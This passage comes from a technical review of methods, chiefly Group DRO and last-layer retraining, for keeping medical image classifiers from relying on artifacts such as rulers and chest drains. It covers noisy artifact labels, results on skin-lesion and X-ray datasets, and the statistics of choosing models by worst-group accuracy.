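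### Experiments with random errors

Stromberg and colleagues then flipped artifact labels in five real datasets and retrained only the last layer. They compared reweighting and subsampling with RAD, their method described earlier, which uses no artifact labels for fitting. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on the three datasets where the errors mattered. In CMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, colour is the misleading cue to whether a digit is below 5.

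| Dataset | Method | No errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Subsampling | 86.1 | 84.1 | 83.0 | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| CelebA | Reweighting | 86.1 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 78.7 | 83.5 |
| MultiNLI | Subsampling | 73.2 | 68.0 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 68.5 |
| MultiNLI | Reweighting | 74.3 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 68.5 |
| CMNIST | Subsampling | 95.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 93.2 | 94.1 |
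| CMNIST | Reweighting | 95.2 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 94.1 |

As the theorem predicts, the two balancing methods got worse at about the same rate. On MultiNLI, 10% wrong labels removed nearly all of the benefit over retraining without any balancing, which reached 65.4%. On CelebA, retraining without any balancing reached only 44.3%, so even labels with 20% errors were far better than none. Balancing only the classes gave about 74% on CelebA, and the two methods would probably approach that level with more label errors.

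Averaging ten models trained on different subsamples, as DFR does, helped only a little. On CelebA, it raised accuracy by about 2 points when 5% of the labels were wrong, but accuracy still fell from 87.3% with no wrong labels to 77.3% with 20% wrong.

According to the paper's abstract, RAD outperforms the methods that use artifact labels on several datasets at only 5% noise, but the detailed results only partly support this. At 5%, RAD ranked between the two balancing methods on CelebA and MultiNLI and behind both on CMNIST. It led from 10% noise upward on CelebA and MultiNLI, and from 15% on CMNIST. RAD was ahead at 5% on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but it was also ahead there with perfect labels. Label errors hardly mattered on these two datasets because the examples used for retraining were already roughly balanced between the two artifact labels.

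Ignoring the labels also hurts performance when they are accurate. With perfect labels, RAD was 2.6 points behind the better balancing method on CelebA and 5.8 points behind on MultiNLI. It also needed a separate set of images with correct artifact labels to choose its settings. A developer who has such a set could use part of it to retrain the last layer, an option the comparison does not include.

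There is also evidence that Group DRO can work with imperfect groups. In the original Group DRO experiments, the researchers trained one CelebA model using the label "wearing lipstick" in place of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four true groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with gender labels and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same strong weight decay. Idrissi and colleagues later reached 79.7% on CelebA with well-tuned ordinary training, which makes the benefit of the imperfect groups less certain. Lipstick also differs from a randomly corrupted gender label because few men wear it, so the groups of blond people without lipstick probably contained nearly all the blond men.

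Group DRO also improved results on test images with misleading artifacts when it used the classifier-made labels of Bissoto and colleagues. This is consistent with the CelebA results above, where noisy labels gave worse results than correct ones but much better results than no balancing.

### Errors that depend on the image

Systematic labeling errors can do a different kind of harm. Suppose an annotator of the ruler dataset misses the faintest 20% of rulers but makes no other mistakes. The group "benign, ruler" shrinks to 360 images, all correctly labeled. The group "melanoma, no ruler" grows from 200 images to 360, and 160 of these have a faint ruler.

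Balancing these groups removes the link between clear rulers and melanoma but strengthens the link between faint rulers and melanoma. Faint rulers are 16 times as common among melanomas as among benign lesions in the original data, and 43 times as common by weight after balancing. The 160 melanomas with a faint ruler belong to a small group, so each image gets a high weight, while the 90 benign lesions with a faint ruler belong to a group of 8,640, so each gets a very low weight. A classifier trained on this mixture could ignore clear rulers and still treat a faint ruler as a sign of melanoma. Testing would barely reveal the problem if the test labels had the same fault, because benign lesions with a faint ruler make up only 1% of their labelled group.

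The labels that Delzer and Bender obtained by clustering heatmaps with SpRAy probably contain errors of this kind. The next table covers the minority groups in their training and validation images. The last column gives the share of images assigned to each group that really belonged to it.

| Dataset and misleading feature | True group size | Images assigned by SpRAy | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
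| Squares, background brightness, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
| Squares, background brightness, asymmetric | 10 | 9 | 100% |
| Smiling, watermark, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| Camelyon17, colour cast, asymmetric | 10 | 11 | 82% |
| Follicles, size | 125 and 114 | 92 and 145 | 76% and 63% |

SpRAy did worst on unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, where only six of the 30 images it assigned to the group belonged there. The researchers suggest that the more transparent watermarks blended into the background. On Camelyon17, most labels in the minority groups were correct, but only 71% and 65% were correct in the two large groups of healthy tissue.

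For four of the nine datasets, Delzer and Bender found no labels good enough for training. These were the asymmetric watermark dataset, both versions of the hair-colour dataset and the symmetric version of Camelyon17, for which they obtained labels in only one class. On the other five, they repeated the corrections with SpRAy labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, measured with true labels.

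| Dataset | Before correction | Last layer, true labels | Last layer, SpRAy labels | Group DRO, true labels | Group DRO, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 50.3 | 49.0 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 | 45.2 | 58.8 | 56.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 40.8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 | 57.5 | 75.6 | 38.6 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 59.3 |

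On average, last-layer retraining lost about 5 points and Group DRO lost 2.5, but the Group DRO average combines two large changes in opposite directions. Group DRO fell below the uncorrected network on Camelyon17, and it improved by 36 points on the watermark dataset when the labels were much worse. Average group accuracy on the watermark dataset rose only from 56.3% to 59.6%. The researchers consider such improvements a sign of unreliable model selection, since most validation sets had only two images in each minority group.

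Wrong validation labels can therefore seriously hurt test performance even when the training labels are good enough. Delzer and Bender saw this with RR-ClArC, the method that penalizes a network's sensitivity to the artifact. On the symmetric watermark dataset with SpRAy labels, they ranked the trained models by validation score and had to select the top one. It did much worse on the test set than the best model trained with true labels, while the twelfth-ranked model would have done about as well. Developers who can check only a few labels by hand should start with the minority groups in the validation set.

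### Labels for only some of the images

If only some images have artifact labels, a classifier trained on them can predict the rest. The predictions are probabilities, and ordinary Group DRO discards this information by placing each image in the most likely group. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, proposed a version called PG-DRO that keeps the probabilities. It minimizes

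max over g of [(1/ñ_g) Σᵢ Q_ig ℓᵢ + C/√ñ_g], with ñ_g = Σᵢ Q_ig,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on image i and Q_ig is the estimated probability that the image belongs to group g. The class is known, so only the artifact is uncertain. A benign lesion with a 70% probability of a ruler counts as 0.7 of an image in "benign, ruler" and 0.3 of an image in "benign, no ruler". If every probability is 0 or 1, this is ordinary Group DRO with the group adjustment.

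The next table gives worst-group accuracy (%) for several ways of training the artifact predictor. It compares ordinary Group DRO on the most likely groups (hard labels) with PG-DRO (soft labels).

| Images used to train the predictor | Waterbirds, hard | Waterbirds, soft | CelebA, hard | CelebA, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled validation set | 88.0 | 91.0 | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| 5% of the validation set | 87.5 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 89.4 |
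| Labelled validation set and unlabelled training images | 89.0 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| 5% of the validation set and unlabelled training images | 87.1 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| No labelled images | 87.6 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 88.8 |

Soft labels did better in nine of the ten comparisons, usually by one to three points, and equally well in the other. Group DRO with true labels for every training image scored 90.7% on Waterbirds and 88.7% on CelebA, so a small labelled set was nearly as good. The combination of hard labels with unlabelled training images is an earlier method called Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA). Its predictor learns from both labelled and unlabelled images before Group DRO trains the final classifier.

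Soft labels help only if the predictor is less certain about the images it gets wrong. In a simulation by Ghosal and Li with 4,000 data points, 100 of them labelled, the predictor was often uncertain about the minority groups, and PG-DRO relied less on the misleading feature than ordinary Group DRO did. If the errors are purely random, the predictor is no less certain about the images it gets wrong. In the ruler example with 5% random errors, every benign image labelled "ruler" has the same 50% chance of containing a ruler, so using these probabilities as weights would still leave about half the weight of "benign, ruler" on images without one.

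The smallest labelled sets are also less realistic than they seem, because the Waterbirds validation set they are drawn from is evenly balanced between the two backgrounds. Five percent of that set is about 60 images. In the ruler example, five percent of the validation set is 50 images. About six would have a ruler, and four of them would show melanomas. A predictor trained on these images might learn to recognise melanomas instead of rulers. Developers should therefore label images of both classes, each with and without the artifact.

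In September 2026, Shen and colleagues presented a version of PG-DRO that trains the artifact predictor for a different purpose. The predictor does not have to be accurate. Instead, the method adjusts it so that the groups it creates produce a good final classifier. As in their bilevel method described earlier, an inner problem fits the last layer, here to unlabelled training images with predicted group probabilities. The outer problem now adjusts the predictor as well as the rest of the network and the penalty strength τ, and it minimizes

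max over g of L_g(validation) + β KL(π_labelled ‖ π_predicted).

The first term is the worst group's loss on a few labelled validation images. The second is small when the predicted groups have about the same proportions as those in the labelled sample, which keeps the predictor from producing unrealistic groups.

The researchers labelled 3% to 15% of the validation images and made the test harder by changing the minority-group images. On CelebA, for example, nobody in the training and validation images wore glasses, but all the blond men in the test set did. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

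| Method | CMNIST | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.6 | 25.0 | 36.8 |
| SSA | 70.0 | 58.6 | 27.4 |
| PG-DRO | 64.3 | 66.7 | 16.1 |
| Bilevel method, fixed τ | 71.0 | 73.3 | 68.0 |
| Bilevel method, learned τ | 71.7 | 76.7 | 68.2 |

On CivilComments, SSA and PG-DRO did worse than ordinary training, so predicted groups can hurt performance when labels are scarce and the test data differ from the training data. The bilevel method had most of its advantage even with a fixed τ. That advantage probably comes from using the labelled validation images to train the network, while the older methods used them only to train the predictor and choose settings. This matters especially on CMNIST, where the researchers rotated the minority digits in the validation and test sets but not in the training set. The CelebA result is less certain because the full test set contains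 only 180 blond men, with or without glasses.

*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) advises against copying artifact labels from similar images. A trained network tends to place images of the same class close together in its feature space, but there is no reason to expect it to do the same for images that share an artifact label.

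### Wrong diagnoses

Errors in the class labels can put images in the wrong groups even when every artifact label is correct. If 1% of the diagnoses in the ruler dataset are wrong, about 86 benign lesions without a ruler move into the group "melanoma, no ruler", and two melanomas leave it. Of the 284 images now in this group, 30% have the wrong diagnosis. A classifier that judges the lesions correctly will have a high loss on those images, so Group DRO will give the group more weight and push the classifier to learn the errors.

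As noted earlier, methods that up-weight misclassified images magnify wrong diagnoses more directly. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* measured the effect by flipping class labels before retraining the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracies in percent. "Corrected" means the researchers first repaired the class labels with the procedure described below. Reweighting used true artifact labels.

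| Dataset | Method | No errors | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Reweighting | 91.6 | 90.9 | 88.3 | 84.8 |
| Waterbirds | RAD | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 |
| Waterbirds | RAD, corrected | 90.9 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 86.9 |
| CelebA | Reweighting | 86.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| CelebA | RAD | 83.9 | 81.8 | 0 | 0 |
| CelebA | RAD, corrected | 83.9 | 83.2 | 82.3 | 79.5 |

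A related method, SELF, was even more sensitive to wrong class labels. It retrains the last layer on a class-balanced selection of the misclassified images with the highest loss, which are also the most likely to be mislabeled. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy fell from 92.8% to 7.6% when 10% of the labels were wrong.

Reweighting with true artifact labels held up much better here than Group DRO did in the Waterbirds experiment with 30% wrong class labels. A likely reason is that the wrong labels affected only the last layer, since the researchers had trained the rest of the network on correct labels.

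The correction replaces each image's class label with the majority label among its k nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. One round is usually enough. When more labels are wrong, k has to be larger so that a small cluster of mislabelled neighbours cannot form the majority.

This works if the classes form separate clusters and the errors are random. Both assumptions may fail for skin lesions, because doctors are more likely to misdiagnose ambiguous ones. The vote could also mislabel the images that matter most. If a network relies on rulers, its features may place a melanoma without a ruler among benign lesions, and the vote would change a correct diagnosis to "benign". An expert should review any changes to images in minority groups.

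### A second artifact without labels

Balancing the data by ruler presence can strengthen the link between melanoma and another artifact. Suppose ink appears on 30% of melanomas without a ruler, 5% of melanomas with one, and 2% of benign lesions. In the original data, 10% of melanomas have ink, five times the share among benign lesions. Balancing gives more weight to melanomas without a ruler, which raises the share of melanomas with ink to 17.5%, almost nine times the benign share. The classifier is also more likely to rely on ink once the ruler no longer helps it predict melanoma.

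Chakraborty and colleagues observed such a shift on UrbanCars, but that dataset has two strong shortcuts by design, so the effect may be weaker on other datasets.

A second artifact can also arise by chance. The black bar that SpRAy found in Camelyon17, for example, appeared only on healthy tissue in Delzer and Bender's symmetric sample. In their hair-colour data, SpRAy often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender, which suggests that the background had become linked to hair colour in their small sample. They had no labels for the black bar or the background colour, so they could not measure how much the classifiers relied on either.

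In small groups, some unrelated features are likely to be overrepresented by chance. Suppose each of 20 unrelated features appears in 20% of images. In a minority group of eight images, there is a 69% chance that at least one of these features appears in at least half of them. Group DRO then gives extra weight to that feature along with the group.

If developers know about the second artifact, they can label it and divide the groups further, as described earlier. If they don't, they should repeat the search for artifacts on the retrained classifier, which may now rely on a cue that the original classifier hardly used.

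## Results in skin lesion and chest X-ray classifiers

Medical images are a harder test for Group DRO than birds on artificial backgrounds, because signs of disease can be subtle and several artifacts often occur together. Bissoto and colleagues (2022) tested it on melanoma detection, using the seven artifacts and just over 90 groups described earlier.

### Trap sets

A random split would keep the same artifact correlations in the test set, so Bissoto and colleagues built "trap sets", in which most artifacts correlate with one diagnosis in the training set and the opposite diagnosis in the test set. The strength of the trap, from 0 to 1, is the probability that the trap procedure rather than chance assigns each image to the training or test set. The table shows correlations with melanoma for six of the artifacts.

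| Artifact | Training, dial at 0 | Test, dial at 0 | Training, dial at 1 | Test, dial at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.36 | −0.44 |
| Ruler | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Hair | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.28 | 0.30 |
| Ink | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Patches | −0.14 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.32 |

The trap does not work for every artifact. The association between gel bubbles and the diagnosis hardly changes between the training and test sets, and patches are associated with benign lesions in both. A classifier that treats a patch as a sign of a benign lesion would therefore benefit from doing so even in the full-strength test.

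The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on 12,360 images from ISIC 2019, tested it on 6,182, and averaged the results over ten runs. They chose the learning rate, weight decay and group adjustment using validation images drawn at random from the training data, so these images had the same bias. They ran the same search over learning rate and weight decay for the other training methods.

They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a random melanoma gets a higher score than a random benign lesion. The curve plots the share of melanomas caught against the share of benign lesions wrongly flagged at every decision threshold.

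### Group DRO and masking

With the dial at 1, the results were:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.58 |
| Representation self-challenging | 0.59 |
| Group DRO | 0.68 |
| Ordinary training, background masked in the test | above 0.72 |
| Group DRO, background masked in the test | 0.74 |
| Group DRO, settings chosen with test data | 0.77 |

Representation self-challenging needs no artifact labels. At each training step it switches off the internal features that currently matter most, which forces the network to learn others. It hardly helped here, while Group DRO gained 10 points.

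Masking changes only the test images. The researchers outlined each lesion, replaced everything outside the outline with random coloured noise, and enlarged the lesion to fill the picture. This raised the AUC of the ordinary network by more than 14 points without retraining. The network had therefore learned useful features of the lesion, but they had too little influence on its predictions when artifacts were visible. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same effect on Waterbirds when they replaced the backgrounds with grey.

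Masking alone can thus produce most of the full method's 16-point gain. Adding Group DRO to masking gained less than 2 more points. However, masking requires an outline of every lesion when the classifier is used, and it doesn't remove hair or ink that lies across the lesion.

The settings in the last row of the table were chosen with test data, which developers normally cannot do, so its results are an upper bound. Better settings would have improved results by up to 9 points, almost as much as switching from ordinary training to Group DRO did.

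Group DRO scored below ordinary training when artifacts had similar correlations with the diagnosis in the training and test sets. Bissoto and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the artifacts as clues, which are still useful on such a test set. This is plausible, but training on many tiny groups may also have made the network worse at using the lesion itself. Results on a random split cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

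The researchers also made heatmaps for melanomas that one of the two networks had misclassified. In many cases the ordinary network focused on a ruler and the Group DRO network on the lesion. The reverse happened much less often. The researchers selected the published examples by hand, so these illustrate the effect without measuring it.

### Four outside test sets

Bissoto and colleagues then tested the networks on images from other collections. Two of these contain clinical photographs, taken without a dermoscope.

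| Test set | Images | Artifacts | Where the correction helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PH2, dermoscopic | 200 | Hair, dark corners | Group DRO without masking, at every dial setting |
| PAD-UFES-20, clinical | 531 | Hair, ink | Group DRO with masking, at every dial setting |
| Derm7pt, clinical | 839 | Hair, a few dark corners, rulers of another style | Group DRO without masking, after highly biased training |
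| Derm7pt, dermoscopic | 872 | Hair, a few dark corners, rulers of another style | Nowhere |

The gains were most consistent on PH2 and PAD-UFES-20, whose artifacts resemble those in the training images. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the networks seem to have learned to ignore the known artifacts rather than to rely on clinically meaningful features. Such a network would have no protection against a new artifact. In a 2024 talk, Bissoto repeated that robustness to artifacts had not produced more robust representations in general.

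Masking did poorly on three of the four sets, possibly because it also removes other clues in the background, each perhaps only weakly linked to the diagnosis. The researchers find this explanation more plausible, and more worrying, than the noisy background being too unfamiliar for the networks, since the same noise had worked well on ISIC 2019. If they are right, the scores of ordinary training and Group DRO on unmasked images are too optimistic, because they partly reflect shortcuts that nobody had labelled. The lesions themselves may also look different in other collections, which would lower every method's score.

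Four test sets are too few for a firm conclusion. The results on the Derm7pt photographs only partly fit the researchers' main explanation, since Group DRO helped there after highly biased training despite the different rulers. On PAD-UFES-20, the gain came with masking, which removes most ink whether or not the network has learned to ignore it. The safest conclusion is the one Bissoto and colleagues gave in their 2022 presentation, that training and masking can improve robustness to known biases.

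### Bandages on malignant lesions

Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation*, studied a single artifact, the coloured patches in the ISIC archive, which they call bandages. Only benign lesions have them, so they added bandages digitally to 100 malignant training images. The other three groups had about 5,000 images each. The table gives accuracy in percent.

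| Method | Average of groups | Malignant, bandage | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Reweighting | 79.3 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| JTT | 79.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 87.1 | 86.5 | 75.8 |
| Group DRO | 84.6 | 76.3 | 76.0 |
| Group DRO with group adjustment | 86.6 | 80.3 | 78.6 |

Group DRO improved the worst group by about 20 points, much more than reweighting did. But Kumar and colleagues plotted the group weights and found that Group DRO had mainly raised the weights of the two groups without bandages. The loss on the 100 malignant images with bandages fell quickly, so these images soon stopped being the worst group.

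The method may have worked for a different reason than intended. Among images without a bandage, the artifact gives no information about the diagnosis, so extra weight on those images trains the network to rely on the lesion. Kumar and colleagues see the unexpected weights as a drawback, because factors other than the bandage determined them. With the group adjustment, most of the weight went to the smallest group and the results improved further. Their adjustment adds a term of 1/√n_g, which is 0.10 for a group of 100 images and 0.014 for a group of 5,205. Once the training losses are small, this difference is enough to determine the weights.

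JTT failed because malignant lesions with a bandage made up only 1.05% to 2.75% of the misclassified images in its error sets, compared with 0.7% of the training data. DFR did best on these lesions, but another group then became the worst-performing, much as in the experiment by Le and colleagues.

All these gains are open to doubt because only the malignant lesions had digitally added bandages. The network may have learned to recognise these bandages, as with the pasted patches described earlier.

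Group DRO also lost its advantage on a second dataset, which Kumar and colleagues divided into 18 groups by three diagnoses and six skin types. The lowest group AUC was 0.62 with ordinary training, 0.64 with Group DRO and 0.67 with reweighting. Skin type is not an artifact, and the network did worst on different groups from those the researchers had expected based on correlations in the data.

### Artificial noise and squares

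In a more recent comparison, Group DRO often failed to beat ordinary training. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, added artifacts to chest X-rays from CheXpert and skin images from ISIC 2017. The artifact was either faint noise over the whole image or a small square in a fixed or random place. They varied how strongly the artifact was linked to the diagnosis.

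The table gives the gap in sensitivity, in percentage points, between images where the artifact points to the right class and images where it points to the wrong one. A classifier that ignores the artifact should have a gap near zero.

| Artifact | Strength of link | Chest, ordinary | Chest, Group DRO | Skin, ordinary | Skin, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 95% | 93.9 | 98.6 | 95.9 | 96.7 |
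| Noise | 75% | 44.5 | 50.7 | 25.3 | 44.4 |
| Fixed square | 95% | 91.2 | 97.8 | 86.1 | 80.0 |
| Fixed square | 75% | 38.7 | 32.9 | 27.3 | 18.3 |
| Random square | 95% | 79.1 | 70.2 | 70.3 | 47.7 |
| Random square | 75% | 20.1 | 11.4 | 18.6 | 5.7 |

Group DRO reduced the gap for randomly placed squares on both datasets and for fixed squares in most cases, but it increased the gap for noise every time. Part of the noise gap is not a learned shortcut, since a network trained on skin images without any artifact still had a gap of 40.9 points when the researchers added noise to the test images, probably because noise hides the texture of the lesion.

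Group DRO's settings may explain some of its failures. Boland and colleagues used the settings its inventors recommended and did not tune them for their data. Bissoto and colleagues searched for good settings, and their result with test data shows that performance depends heavily on which settings are chosen.

Boland and colleagues' own method did much better, with gaps between 5 and 37 points at the 95% strength. It trains a "teacher" network on a fifth of the data, kept free of the artifact. A second network then learns from the remaining images while matching the teacher's predictions at several layers. This method had an advantage in the comparison, because Group DRO had no access to the artifact-free images.

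Other work suggests combining group balancing with methods that change the network's internal features. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with Group DRO while discouraging features that reveal the bandage, then refitted its last layer on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy reached 80.0%, slightly above the 78.6% from Group DRO with the adjustment.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) supports the same conclusion. One of its three datasets was for detecting fluid around the lungs, with patient sex as the misleading feature. One test reversed the correlation between sex and fluid, as in the trap sets. Across the datasets, the most consistent method combined balanced groups with a penalty that separates features of the disease from features of the confounder. Since sex is not an artifact, this is only indirect evidence about rulers or tubes.

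### Chest drains and untreated patients

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. Many images labelled "pneumothorax" show patients who already have a drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead. It is then least reliable for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) found that its pneumothorax classifier was overconfident, and that the classifier's probabilities were slightly closer to the true frequencies for patients with a drain than for those without.

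A lack of drain labels long limited the use of group methods. The chest X-ray training data in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) had no group labels, so the researchers could not apply Group DRO or group reweighting. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) then released non-expert drain labels for some CheXpert images with a pneumothorax. Two studies from 2026 built on these labels.

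Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a drain detector on the part of CheXpert with drain labels, applied it to the rest, and kept only the images on which it was most confident. In their training data, 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of patients without a pneumothorax. They tested DFR but not Group DRO.

The last column of the table covers the hard cases, comparing patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain with patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. The middle column covers the other two groups, in which the presence or absence of a drain matches the diagnosis. The researchers trained all of DenseNet, an image network, but trained only a new classifier on top of MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, which are large pretrained medical models.

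| Model and method | AUC, drain points the right way | AUC, drain points the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| DenseNet, DFR | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| DenseNet, recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| MedSigLIP, DFR | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| MedSigLIP, recalibrated | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| MedImageInsight, ordinary training | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| MedImageInsight, DFR | 0.75 | 0.69 |
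| MedImageInsight, recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.90 |

With ordinary training, the DenseNet gave the untreated patient the higher score in only 23% of such pairs. DFR raised this to 45%, which is still slightly worse than guessing. On the two pretrained models, DFR gained only about 5 points in the hard cases and lost about 15 in the easy ones.

Recalibration did much better. Kina and Petersen argue that ordinary training builds each group's disease rate into the scores. If the two classes are equally common, 75% of the patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without. A score of 0.75 with a drain then gives as little information about the lung itself as 0.25 without one. Kina and Petersen therefore adjust the scores separately for images with and without a drain, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups, which changes both scores in this example to 0.5.

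This adjustment leaves the network unchanged, so the DenseNet must already have contained some information about the lung. But using the adjustment requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, which a classifier trained with Group DRO does not need. It may also have overcorrected on the two pretrained models, since the hard cases then had a higher AUC than the easy ones. The test set had only 100 images, 25 from each of the four groups, so small differences between methods are unreliable.

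The second study, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), used training data in which a drain perfectly predicted pneumothorax. All 576 training patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, and none of the 576 others did. Two groups, patients with only a pneumothorax and patients with only a drain, were therefore empty, so Group DRO could not be used effectively. A linear classifier trained on these data, using a fixed, pretrained X-ray network, had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%. The same classifier trained on balanced groups reached 56.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Each test group had 25 patients, so the 95% margin of error for the 56% is about 19 percentage points.

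Fel and colleagues also penalized the classifier for reacting to the internal features that represent the drain. In several cases this matched or exceeded balanced training, even when a language model had picked out the features without drain labels. The method did best with eight directions in the feature space instead of one, possibly because drains vary in side and position, or because the language model also found other misleading cues, such as heart monitor leads. It still needed images of untreated patients with a pneumothorax, because it used 600 additional images drawn equally from all four groups.

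*Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) tested Group DRO on two sets of chest X-rays with misleading features such as medical devices. The Group DRO classifier performed better on the minority groups than one trained the ordinary way. The researchers also generated altered versions of the images that changed each classifier's answer. The region of the misleading feature changed strongly in the versions for the ordinary classifier but hardly at all in those for the Group DRO classifier.

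Balancing data by chest drain can also reduce performance gaps between groups not defined by drains, such as men and women. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), pneumothorax detection performance on CheXpert differed significantly between men and women when drains occurred at their natural frequencies (p < 0.001), but not when the data were balanced by drain (p > 0.1). The paper attributes much of the gap to the drain shortcut, since men and women in the data had drains at different rates.

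A simpler design excludes every image with a drain. The two systems in *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* reached AUCs above 0.94 with this design. It suits a tool meant to find new cases, if enough images of untreated patients remain for training. However, these AUCs do not measure how well the systems would perform on patients who already have a drain, for example when a doctor needs to know whether the lung has collapsed again.

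## Choosing and testing the retrained model

Retraining produces a candidate network at every epoch for every combination of settings. The choice among them can matter almost as much as the training method, as it did in the skin-lesion experiments of Bissoto and colleagues.

### Selecting by group accuracy

In the ruler example, the rule "ruler means melanoma" has a higher average accuracy than a network that ignores the ruler and is right 88% of the time in every group. A developer who selects the candidate with the highest average accuracy would choose the ruler rule, even if Group DRO produced the better network during training. Selecting by worst-group accuracy or by the mean of the group accuracies would lead the developer to choose the better network.

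On the symmetric version of Camelyon17, the uncorrected network that Delzer and Bender selected by average accuracy scored 99.0% on the validation images and 9.2% in the worst group of the test set. Selecting by average accuracy can also lead to low worst-group accuracy with methods designed to resist shortcuts. *Just Train Twice* tested Learning from Failure, which trains a deliberately biased network and gives more weight to the images that this network performs poorly on. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 77.2% when the researchers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy and 24.4% when they chose them by average accuracy.

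Average group accuracy is steadier than worst-group accuracy because it uses the images of every group. If the true accuracy is 80% in every group, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 8.9 points for the 20 validation melanomas without a ruler and 2.9 points for the mean of the four groups. But the mean can rise while the worst group gets worse. When Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on the symmetric hair-colour dataset, average group accuracy rose from 72.7% to 73.1% although worst-group accuracy fell. One compromise is to select by average group accuracy among candidates whose worst-group accuracy meets a minimum set in advance. Delzer and Bender also tried selecting by average group loss and saw no substantial difference.

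Developers who plan to retrain the last layer should compare candidate networks after retraining it, because a network with poor worst-group accuracy may still have good features. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore refits the last layer of every saved network on group-balanced validation images, then keeps the network with the highest worst-group accuracy. The method averaged 87.0%, against 83.9% for the best competitor with the same labels, although part of this gain may come from its different feature training. Because the method uses the labelled validation images both to refit and to rank the networks, the selected network's validation score is likely to be too high.

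### How uncertain the scores are

For a group with n images and a true accuracy of p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Images in the group | Standard error at 90% accuracy | 95% interval at 90% | 95% interval at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 | ±13 | ±18 |
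| 56 | 4.0 | ±8 | ±10 |
| 140 | 2.5 | ±5 | ±7 |
| 250 | 1.9 | ±4 | ±5 |

An interval of ±5 points requires about 140 images if the true accuracy is 90% and about 250 if it is 80%. The ruler example has only 200 melanomas without a ruler, so a test this precise would use most or all of them.

The formula is unreliable for very small groups. With two validation images, a group can score only 0%, 50% or 100%, and a perfect score is compatible with any true accuracy above about 16%.

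Comparing two networks adds uncertainty. Suppose a paper reports that accuracy in the worst group rose from 42 of 56 images (75%) to 48 of 56 (86%). If the researchers tested the networks on different images, the 11-point gain has a margin of error of about 15 points. If they used the same images, they can get a more informative comparison from the images that only one network classified correctly. If the retrained network corrected six errors and made no new ones, a difference at least that large would arise by chance 3% of the time between equally good networks. If it corrected ten errors and made four new ones, the gain would be the same, but the probability would be 18%.

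### Biases from taking the lowest and the highest score

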